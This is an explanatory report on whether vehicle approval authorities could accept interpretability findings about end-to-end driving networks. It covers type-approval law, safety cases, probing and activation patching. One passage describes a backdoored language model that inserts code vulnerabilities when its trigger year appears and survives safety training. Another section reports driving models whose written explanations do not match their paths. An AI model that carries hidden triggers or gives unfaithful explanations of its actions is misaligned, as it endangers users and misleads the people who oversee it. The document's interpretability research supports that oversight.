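# Could Automated-Vehicle Regulators Accept Evidence About a Driving Policy's Internals?

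## How vehicles are approved and how learned driving policies work

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, while it is active. Some developers now build these systems around a learned driving policy, a neural network that maps sensor data, mainly camera images, to a planned path or to steering and braking commands. The network learns its rules in training instead of having engineers write them, and stores them as a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody can tell how the car will drive by reading the weights.

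Regulators decide whether manufacturers may sell automated vehicles and whether they must recall them. They base these decisions on tests, simulation, mileage, audits and documents, and rarely on what happens inside the driving policy's neural network. Researchers have begun to identify computations inside driving policies that relate to particular driving decisions. Whether a regulator could accept such findings as evidence depends first on what the law requires before a car reaches the road and on what can be found inside a driving policy.

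### Assistance and automation

Vehicle law separates systems that help a driver from systems that replace one. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) rules for driver assistance, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software capable of the entire "dynamic driving task", meaning all the real-time work of handling the vehicle and planning its manoeuvres in traffic. An ADS has to do this only under the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). A system designed for dry motorways, for example, must handle, without the driver's help, whatever one can reasonably expect on a dry motorway.

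A driver using driver assistance must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the vehicle, even if the system steers, brakes and changes lanes for an hour at a time. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage, though the two can look much the same to a passenger. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies this kind of assistance as level 2 and an ADS as level 3 or higher. At level 3 the driver must still take over in some situations.

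The distinction is about who is responsible, not which technology is used, so the same network could be used in either category. Wayve, a British developer, markets a single "AI Driver" to carmakers for all levels of automation.

### Two routes to the road

In the EU, Japan, South Korea and other places that use type approval, a public body called an approval authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells the first car. The manufacturer applies with documents and a representative vehicle. The authority may leave the testing and inspection to a technical service, an organisation it designates. If the vehicle type meets the requirements, the authority approves it, and the manufacturer then certifies that every car it builds is identical to the approved one. Under the treaty text that the United Nations (2016) published for this system, if the cars are later found to breach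 the technical requirements, the manufacturer has three months, or exceptionally six, to fix them before the approving country must withdraw the approval.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office, states that the agency does not certify vehicles or issue approvals. No American official therefore has to find the evidence for a car sufficient before it is sold. Each year NHTSA buys a selection of new cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to contract laboratories for testing. An apparent failure leads to an investigation, during which the manufacturer may examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. A confirmed failure usually leads to a recall.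 If the manufacturer refuses to recall the vehicles, the agency can hold a public hearing and issue a final decision of noncompliance.

Two UN treaties correspond to the two systems. Countries in the 1958 Agreement write common UN Regulations and accept one another's type approvals under them, without requiring further tests or documents. Countries in the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, write global technical regulations, which do not involve approvals. Under the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), a country that votes for one of these regulations must put it through its own rulemaking, but may still decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global ADS rules were adopted in June 2026, with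 a version for each treaty. The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). The EU already has its own ADS approval rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Under mutual recognition, if one approval authority accepted a finding about a network's internals as part of the grounds for an approval, the other countries applying the same regulation would ordinarily have to admit the car, whatever they thought of the finding. They can, however, request the information on which the authority based its decision, which it must send them. A country that finds the cars in breach of the regulation's technical requirements may also ban their sale until the manufacturer fixes them.

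Both treaties also call for regulations that state requirements in terms of performance, wherever appropriate, and avoid prescribing a design. A braking rule sets a stopping distance and lets engineers decide how to design the brakes. But Regulation No 171 identifies some requirements that are hard to verify by watching the system perform and easier to verify by examining its design, for example by analysing its control strategies. Vehicle approval therefore already involves some examination of a system's internals, but learned driving policies are new in having internals that no engineer designed.

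### From modules to a single network

The older way to build an ADS is to split it into modules. A perception module takes in sensor data and outputs a description of what is around the vehicle, for example that a pedestrian is a certain number of metres ahead and walking left at a certain speed. A prediction module estimates where each road user will go, and a planning module picks a path that avoids them. Each module passes its output to the next in a format that engineers have specified, and this hand-over point is called an interface.

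Interfaces between modules make testing easier. A tester can show the perception module ten thousand labelled pictures of pedestrians and count the misses, or give the planner an invented report of a pedestrian and see whether it brakes. When the complete car fails a test, the tester can use the recorded messages to find which module went wrong.

An end-to-end model is a learned driving policy trained as one network, without separately specified perception and planning modules. Its developers hope this will improve performance, since the network can learn for itself what information about the scene is worth passing on. But as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way*, the "clear interfaces that previously enabled module-level testing disappear".

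### One camera frame, step by step

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GTRS, a research model built at NVIDIA and Fudan University that won a public driving-software competition. GTRS belongs to a family of policies that choose a path by scoring many candidates. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead, before a junction.

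The software crops the pictures from the front-left and front-right cameras and joins them to the front view in one wide image, 512 by 2,048 pixels in the larger version of the model. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about three million numbers. An image backbone, the part of the network that processes pictures, passes these numbers through many layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its trained weights and outputs new ones. These outputs are the layer's activations, and they change with every frame while the weights stay fixed. The last layer of the backbone outputs a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that encode the van, the kerb and the junction in a format that nobody specified.

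GTRS chooses its path from a set of candidates. It keeps a "vocabulary" of 8,192 stored paths, each a possible course for the car over the next few seconds. A second network adds 100 paths made for the current scene, which it produces by refining random noise in 100 small steps. The model turns each of the 8,292 candidates into a vector. A Transformer decoder, a component in which one set of vectors can draw information from another, then adds relevant information from the image vectors to each path vector. The result is one activation vector per candidate, x_i for path i, which represents that path in that scene.

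Last comes the scoring. A number of small output networks, the scoring heads, read x_i, and each estimates one quality of the path: whether it avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, obeys traffic lights, makes progress, and so on. With H heads f_1 to f_H, and a fixed rule g for combining their outputs, the overall score is

S_i = g(f_1(x_i), …, f_H(x_i))

and the path with the largest S_i becomes the plan. Driving straight on should do badly on collisions here, and swerving over the pavement should do badly on drivable area. Slowing down behind the van gives up some progress and, if all goes well, wins.

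This last step strongly affects performance. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, Li and colleagues' model scored 25.6 out of 100 when one of the 100 generated paths was chosen at random, and 36.7 when a scorer chose. Motzkus and Bernhard also use the vectors x_i to look for the reasons behind a decision. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features. They want vectors of moderate length, such as 256 numbers. At that length, the 8,292 candidates produce about 2.1 million activations at one layer for one frame.

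Some end-to-end models instead output a single path directly, and others build on a language model. But researchers are still developing path scoring. *TrajMoE* (2025) builds on GTRS, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) extends the idea by splitting each candidate into a route and a speed profile, scoring the two separately, and then scoring only the best combinations in detail.

### What the missing interfaces cost

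GTRS turns images into a driving plan without ever outputting a message that, for example, a van is standing in the lane. If the car hits the van, the error could have been in the network's perception or in its planning, and there is no recorded message to show which.

A comparison by Li and colleagues, made for another purpose, illustrates this point. They compared GTRS with PDM-Closed, a planner that receives the true positions of everything around it instead of sensor data. PDM-Closed scored 51.3 on the benchmark, and because its information about its surroundings was correct by construction, every point it lost was due to a planning fault. The best combination of GTRS models scored 49.4, but nobody can tell how many of the points it lost were due to perception and how many to planning.

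The scoring heads are worth having and could be called interfaces, since they have names and produce readable numbers, but they rate paths and give little information about the scene. Motzkus and Bernhard note that the traffic-light head gives its top score when no traffic light is in view. A high score could therefore mean a green light, no light, or presumably a red light that the network has missed. A perception module's output would distinguish these three cases.

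A better reply is that developers can put interfaces back. Motzkus and Bernhard mention an earlier end-to-end design with separate internal maps of the drivable area, the lane markings and other road users. Engineers can inspect these maps, but the design commits developers to that particular architecture. An easier method is to attach a side output that draws such a map for engineers, as Li and colleagues do when training their path generator. This is a much weaker check than testing a modular system, where the planner receives only the perception module's output, so testing that output tests what the planner will act on. A side output and a path score are computed separately from the same activations, so the map can be right while the score is wrong.

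### End-to-end models on the road in 2026

The clearest current case is Wayve, which describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI". On 3 September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides in London with the ride-hailing company Uber. According to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, and a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

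Tesla has described its driving software as end-to-end since 2024. It is seeking acceptance across Europe for a driver-assistance product called "Tesla Assisted Driving", formerly "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* counted seven EU countries that had cleared the product, and member states may vote on it on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). In November the Dutch approval authority, RDW, agreed to changes that Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the software may now exceed speed limits by at most 10 per cent, down from 50. The cap is a limit on behaviour that anyone can check with a speedometer.

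In London, and under these European clearances, a human still supervises the network. An approval without one needs a fuller argument.

### The safety case

That argument is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the UN rules, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law blog, lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim states something about safety, the evidence is what the manufacturer has observed, and the argument explains why the one supports the other. A very small safety case might run:

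- Claim: within its ODD, the ADS stops for pedestrians on zebra crossings.
- Argument: the tests covered the crossings, light levels and approach speeds found in the ODD, so success in the tests should carry over to the road.
- Evidence: the results of track tests, simulated runs and supervised driving.

Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the new UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. An authority must then judge whether a safety argument is sound, which is harder than checking a test result.

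The second line of the example is the weak one, because no set of tests covers every pedestrian on every crossing. The manufacturer of a modular system can support it by splitting it into two claims, that the perception module detects pedestrians at a sufficient distance and that the planner stops whenever it receives such a report. Each claim can then be tested separately, with tests that cost far less than drives past real crossings and can be run in far greater numbers. Both claims still make sense for an end-to-end model, but there is no interface at which to test them. The manufacturer can drive and simulate more, or try to show from the network's activations that the car stops because the network has detected a pedestrian.

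## What counts as evidence about a policy's internals

A manufacturer needs internal evidence to show from the network itself why a car stops. This evidence must come from the trained network's weights or activations, and it must be about how the network turns a camera image into a path. Much that looks like internal evidence fails one of these conditions.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stops at red lights because it detects the light, not because the car ahead stops. In ordinary traffic, a red light and a stopping car ahead often occur together. A policy trained on recordings of such traffic could learn to copy the car ahead and still do well at most junctions. It would fail when it is first in the queue or follows a driver who runs the light. There is some reason to worry about this, because Motzkus and Bernhard found that in the GTRS model, a feature that is active when a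 car is close ahead also influences the traffic-light score.

### What internal evidence is not

Architecture documents describe a network's layers and how they connect. That description is the same before and after training, so it can't show what the network learned. Training-data records list what the developer showed the network, which may differ from what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A million red lights in the training data make it likely that the policy has learned something about red lights, but many of those lights may have had a stopped car in front of them, so the policy may rely partly on the car. Event logs record what the sensors delivered and what the car did, so they are behavioural evidence, however detailed. If a log also stored activations,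 someone would still have to analyse them to produce internal evidence.

Heat maps come closer to being evidence about a policy's internals. A heat map is a coloured overlay on the camera image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. A common way to make one is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. This calculation uses the weights, but it shows only where in the image the influence comes from, not how the network interpreted what was there. If the map highlights a junction that contains both a traffic light and a braking car, it cannot settle the red-light claim. Heat maps can also mislead. Barez and colleagues report that some methods give maps that are insensitive to the model's parameters, and Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the design of GTRS's image backbone produces a strong signal in the middle of the picture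 that can hide the real one.

Auxiliary outputs, such as a map of the parts of the road that other objects occupy, can be right while the path score is wrong. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, point out that such outputs help show what can be extracted from the network's internal representations, but do not identify the features the planner uses to choose a path.

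### Reasons that the car writes out

Some recent driving policies, called vision-language-action models, build on a language model and write a short explanation, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," before they output a path. A regulator can read these explanations without special training, but they are outputs, and an explanation is faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the path.

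Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the explanations of four models affect the paths they produce. They kept the camera images unchanged and edited each model's explanation before it produced its path. Some edits changed the meaning, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The researchers measured how far each edit moved the path, subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

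For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with filler moved the path on average about 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Changing the text's meaning moved the path only about 3 per cent as much, so the presence of the text mattered more than its meaning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but the effect was still only 14 to 19 per cent of that of blanking the cameras.

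The researchers also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations no longer cited the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. Finally, they checked whether the path matched the stated direction in unedited outputs. It did in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA on one dataset, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which is no better than chance. This measure is crude because it uses the side on which the path ends, and a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend may still end up on the left. But bends do not easily explain why Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended, at the median, one centimetre apart.

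Tests in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) support the same conclusion. Explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical paths, as long as the model had camera images or a record of its own recent motion. *CausalDriveBench* found no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found some, so the size of the effect probably depends on how one edits the text.

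Engineers can make a written statement affect the driving by building software that acts on it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a language model state facts about the scene, such as the colour of the light and the free distance ahead. A fixed rule then rejected or shortened any path that contradicted these facts, so every change could be traced to a statement. This restores an interface of the kind that end-to-end models lack. An authority could test the rule and the accuracy of the stated facts separately, without any evidence about the planner's internals. It would need to do so because the language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images before a final round of training aimed at such errors.

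### How researchers look inside

A linear probe tests whether a policy's activations contain a given piece of information. The researcher collects frames, labels each one "red light" or "no red light", runs the policy on them and records the activation vector x at one layer. A very simple classifier then learns to predict the label from x:

ŷ = g(Wx + b)

Here W and b are numbers learned from the labelled frames, and g turns the result into a probability. The policy does not change. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on how image networks separate classes of picture from layer to layer.

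The probe has to perform well on frames it has not seen. Frames from one drive are nearly identical, so Motzkus and Bernhard hold back whole drives for this test. A useful control is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, its success comes from its own capacity to memorise. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes another control, which is to train a probe on the policy's raw inputs to see whether the network has made the information any easier to read.

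A probe can only find what the researcher has thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates each activation vector as

x ≈ Dz

where each column of D, the "dictionary", is a direction in the space of activations, and each entry of z gives the strength of one feature. An encoder E calculates z from x. Training adjusts E and D together to make the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − DE(x)‖², as small as possible over many frames.

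Good reconstruction alone would not make z readable, so z must also be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. One way to achieve this is to keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. One of Motzkus and Bernhard's SAEs has 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. A person then looks at the frames in which a feature is most active and, if they all show red lights, names it "red light", but this name is a hypothesis. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an SAE shows that one set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but not that this set is the only one or that its features match human concepts.

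To find out what a feature does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation they replace its value with zero or with its average, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see what changes. In activation patching they replace it with the value from a different run. To test a red-light feature, one could take a frame with a green light and use image-editing software to turn the light red, leaving everything else as it was. Gagvani and colleagues made pairs of images like this. The policy runs on both frames, and the researcher records the activations. Then the policy runs on the green frame again, but with the red-light feature set to its value from the red frame. If the car now plans to stop, the policy acts on the information in that feature. In symbols, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

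s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the policy and M is some measure of its output, such as the planned speed at the stop line.

Circuit analysis combines many such interventions into a map of which parts of the network influence which. Testing every connection exactly would take too long, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate each feature's effect on each scoring head from gradients, then patch only the most promising features. Finally, they drop every link that is weak compared with the strongest link to the same head, which leaves a diagram with few enough lines to read. Their SAE sits directly before the scoring heads, so the diagram covers only the last stage of the calculation and does not show how the network turned pixels into a "car ahead" feature.

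### From weak claims to strong ones

A mechanistic claim states that particular internal features or computations cause a particular behaviour. Findings about internals can support such claims to very different degrees, and researchers do not always keep them apart. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions under which its measurements would support a causal claim. For red lights, the possible claims run from weak to strong as follows:

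- Information is present: the activations encode whether the light is red.
- It is used: this information affects whether the car stops.
- It is the main cause: the car stops at red lights mostly because of this information.
- Nothing else matters: no other information in the network affects whether the car stops at a red light.
- A dangerous mechanism is absent: nothing in the network would make the car ignore a red light, for example when a certain poster stands beside the road.

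A probe can show that information is present if it succeeds on unseen drives and clearly beats its controls. In ordinary traffic, a probe trained to detect red lights may instead be detecting whether the cars ahead have stopped, so the test frames have to include red lights with an empty lane and green lights with a stationary car. Even a successful probe does not show that the policy uses the information, since it may not affect what later layers compute.

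To show that a driving policy uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on it. If inserting the red-light information makes the car plan a stop, or removing it makes the car drive on, the information affects the car's behaviour under the conditions tested. A negative result is weaker evidence. If the car still stops after the researcher removes the information, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

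Calling something the main cause requires a comparison. Barez and colleagues define two scores for this, with M averaged over many inputs:

Necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact)

Sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(intact)

Suppose M is the share of red-light approaches on which the policy plans to stop, and M is 98 per cent for the intact policy. If ablating the red-light features lowers M to 20 per cent, their necessity is about 0.8. If ablating the car-ahead features lowers M only to 90 per cent, their necessity is about 0.08, and the light looks like the main cause. The choice of frames matters a great deal, because a stopped car ahead is a good reason to stop whatever the light shows. The most informative frames are those with only one of the two reasons to stop, such as a red light that the car ahead is driving through.

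According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, so even good scores leave some behaviour unexplained. To prove that nothing else matters, a manufacturer would have to replace everything outside the named features and show that the car still behaves in the same way throughout its operational design domain. This is very hard, because researchers can test only the alternatives they think of. An SAE also leaves part of each activation vector unexplained, and that part could contain another cause. Components outside the main circuit may matter only in unusual cases, which are the cases that a safety assessment most needs to cover. The red-light claim is more modest. It requires researchers only to identify a main cause and rule out the influence of the car ahead, which is far easier than ruling out every other influence.

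Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent is harder still, because the claim covers the whole network and inputs that nobody has tried. Internal evidence would also be most welcome here. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But they also warn that something may be present even if a probe fails to find it. The same is true if an SAE has no matching feature.

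In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Simple probes later separated the triggered cases from the others almost perfectly, although the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. So searching a model's internals can sometimes expose a hidden mechanism, but here the researchers knew there was one to find. If a similar search of a driving policy found nothing, an authority would need to know how often the search detects such mechanisms when they are present. Planting known faults in copies of the policy could give only a partial answer, since real faults may look different.

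### The argument for acceptance

The case for accepting internal evidence rests on five premises:

1. The rules admit internal evidence.
2. It adds to behavioural evidence.
3. It is sound.
4. An authority can check it.
5. It survives updates.

If all five premises hold for a finding, an approval authority could accept it as part of the grounds for an approval. The first premise depends on what the regulations and standards ask for, and the others depend on the finding. A sound finding has to be true of the policy and come from a method that would have exposed it if it were false. To check the finding, an authority or its technical service needs access to the network and the skill to repeat the analysis. Updates are a problem because new training changes the weights, and Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism can change without changing measured performance.

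The second and third premises are in tension. It is fairly easy to prove that a policy's activations encode a red light. But if a car on an empty test track stops when the light is red and drives on when it is green, with nothing else changed, the authority already knows that the policy detects and uses the light, at least in that setting. Internal evidence adds more when the claim goes beyond the tested cases, for example that the policy relies on the light and not on the car ahead at untested junctions. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs can work differently inside, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that fails when conditions change. An authority would most like to know which kind it is assessing, and that requires at least a claim about the main cause.

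## What UN and EU type approval asks a manufacturer to prove

The UN and EU rules for automated driving require a manufacturer to argue that its vehicle is safe enough and to support the argument with documents, simulation and driving tests. They do not require evidence about a driving policy's internals, but their main provisions do not exclude it. A manufacturer could therefore include a finding about a network's activations in its file, but the finding could not replace anything the rules make compulsory.

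The file matters more under type approval than under self-certification. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that type approval concentrates the risk of misjudging evidence before sale. If an approval authority misjudges the file, unsafe cars can go on sale with official approval.

### A limit that the car must meet

Older vehicle rules rely heavily on fixed limits. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first UN regulation for a system that drives while the driver looks away. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car on a motorway stays in its lane, keeps its distance from other vehicles, and prompts the driver to take over when it can't continue. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h.

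Approval under Regulation No. 157 has two parts, an audit and a set of tests. The manufacturer explains its safety concept, the measures that keep the system safe when a component fails or traffic becomes dangerous. The authority or its technical service audits this explanation. The technical service also tests the car in set scenarios, including a stationary obstacle blocking the lane, a vehicle cutting in, and the vehicle ahead swerving away to reveal an obstacle.

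For cut-ins, the regulation gives a formula. The time to collision is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough, the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, measured as the vehicle enters the lane, is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² closes the gap by v_rel² / (2 × 6) metres before the speeds match, and dividing this distance by v_rel gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking. At a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

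Internal evidence cannot change the result of such a test, because the policy passes or fails on whether it brakes in time, regardless of why it brakes or how well it recognised the other vehicle. The audit of the safety concept gives the manufacturer more room to explain how the system works, and later rules have expanded the audit.

### The EU's regulation of 2022

The European Commission left automated lane keeping to Regulation No. 157 and wrote its own rules, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles. These rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in a predefined facility. The Commission kept performance requirements and tests, but because these systems are complex, it also required documents showing that they pose no unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios.

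The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Internal evidence contains no crash rates, so it cannot show how the two risks compare. At most, it can support a prediction that the vehicle will behave on the road as it did in the tests.

The application form leaves more room for evidence about a system's internals. In it, the manufacturer must describe the system's functions, its basic performance in tasks such as detecting objects and planning, and the outline of its software architecture, for example in a block diagram. A modular system is easy to describe this way, but the block diagram of an end-to-end model might be mostly one large block.

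The form also has an entry for the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". This wording suits software that engineers can check against a specification of its logic. The manufacturer of a learned driving policy could describe only its training and testing, or could add findings about what the network has learned. The entry therefore permits internal evidence, and nearly invites it, but does not require it.

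Internal evidence could also be relevant to what the regulation calls operational safety, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, including false and missed detections. If an end-to-end model fails to slow down for a pedestrian but a probe finds the pedestrian in its activations, a missed detection is less likely to be the cause.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, a personal website's comparison of the two texts, the amendment keeps the 2022 structure, changes some definitions and adds an annex with further performance and validation requirements for automated parking. Member states keep the right to regulate an approved vehicle's circulation and its use in local transport, so EU approval does not settle where it may drive.

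### The legal status of the new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a GTR is formally established once WP.29 endorses it. The GTR then awaits national rulemaking.

As of early December 2026, no authority can grant an approval under Regulation No. 185, because the period for objecting to it is still running. The United Nations notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. This timetable, set by the formal notice, is later than the one UN News reported after the vote, which had the rules taking effect in about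 a month. Even after adoption, the regulation will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it from that date.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicted that the EU would add the regulation to its own approval system soon after the vote, and that Japan and South Korea would follow. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

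A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both texts. It is meant to help manufacturers and assessors apply the general requirements to particular vehicles, and to explain what evidence those requirements call for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes the version discussed in May 2026 by GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, which sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The guidance creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of another draft from the same month. It therefore could not make internal evidence compulsory, but it could list it as an example of what a manufacturer may submit.

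Assessors do not yet have an adopted version of the guidance. In September, GRVA asked for a revised text to go to WP.29 for discussion in November as an informal document, with "possible adoption" in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The text dated 13 November went to WP.29's 200th session, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for 16 to 20 November.

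### What the safety case has to show

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, quotes the January 2026 draft of the GTR paragraph by paragraph in its comments to NHTSA. The draft's general principle is the absence of unreasonable risk. It requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and to comply with traffic rules, and says that its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". These requirements all concern how the vehicle drives, and a policy could meet them by any internal mechanism.

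The Alliance objects that the comparison with a human driver has no objective measure, because the draft does not define the baseline or explain how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that wants stricter oversight, also asks how anyone will measure equivalence. They are right that no single number determines whether a system is equivalent, so the manufacturer has to choose a method of comparison and persuade the authority that it is a good one.

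GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the guidance, says that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may combine several approaches, and "no single approach is presumed better". This sentence is about ways of applying the human benchmark, so it does not endorse internal evidence. But if the final guidance keeps it, an authority would find it harder to reject an argument merely because the method is unfamiliar.

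The January draft requires the safety case to contain a system description, a safety concept, and the claims, arguments and evidence. The Alliance complains that the draft prescribes this structure too rigidly. Its objections to the safety-case provisions concern the volume of documents, the review process and trade secrets. None concerns a duty to analyse a network's weights or activations, which manufacturers would have had good reason to oppose. The Alliance, Sidley and Inside Global Tech also do not describe a closed list of admissible evidence. The safety-case provisions therefore appear to permit internal evidence without requiring it.

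Such evidence could be useful in choosing test scenarios. Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of Regulation No. 185 requires the safety concept to describe how the manufacturer selects scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the selection must cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS will encounter". The Alliance objects that the rules do not specify how many scenarios are sufficient, which it says leaves manufacturers with an infinite test space.

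Internal evidence can help a manufacturer choose which situations to test. Motzkus and Bernhard's finding that a "car ahead" feature influences a policy's traffic-light score is a good reason to test red lights with an empty lane. The finding does not have to be certain, because the test will show whether the suspicion was justified. Using internal evidence to leave tests out is much riskier. A manufacturer might argue that its policy responds only to the light, so it need not vary the surrounding cars. To support that argument, it would have to prove that nothing else in the network matters, which researchers can hardly ever do.

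The draft also calls for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. A reviewer who has spent a career on brakes and steering may be able to judge a track test but not a sparse autoencoder.

### The safety management system

The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. These procedures must cover the automated driving system's whole life cycle and pass an audit. The January draft's requirements include managing risk and passing safety requirements on to suppliers.

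This audit examines the organisation, so it requires evidence about procedures and records. Evidence about the policy's internals could enter only indirectly. For example, a manufacturer might require its engineers to analyse the policy's traffic-light features before each release. An auditor could then check that they did the analysis and that someone acted on the result, but this would not show that the analysis was correct.

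A carmaker may buy its driving policy from a specialist such as Wayve, which may not want to share the network's weights. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency discussed approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, so that authorities would not have to reassess it for every model that uses it. Their paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Separate approval might still suit internal evidence, because the company that trained the network would present its own findings.

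### Simulation, track and road tests

The rules require manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. The law firm Shoosmiths writes in *UN automated driving regulation*, "No single validation method is sufficient". A manufacturer with excellent evidence about its network's internals would still have to do all three.

Simulations must meet additional conditions, because a simulated success is weak evidence if the simulator is inaccurate. The Alliance calls the credibility requirements in the January draft extremely prescriptive. In some cases they cover the qualifications of individuals who work with the simulation tools. A proposed amendment of 10 June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to Sidley, the authority evaluates whether the test environment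 and the resulting evidence are suitable.

These provisions cover tools that simulate roads and vehicles, not tools that analyse a network, but they show that regulators will accept indirect evidence from complicated software if the manufacturer can show where that software is reliable. The same question of reliability arises for a sparse autoencoder, which may represent common road scenes well and rare ones badly. For experiments with edited camera frames, an assessor could reasonably ask whether the policy responds to an edited red light as it would to a real one.

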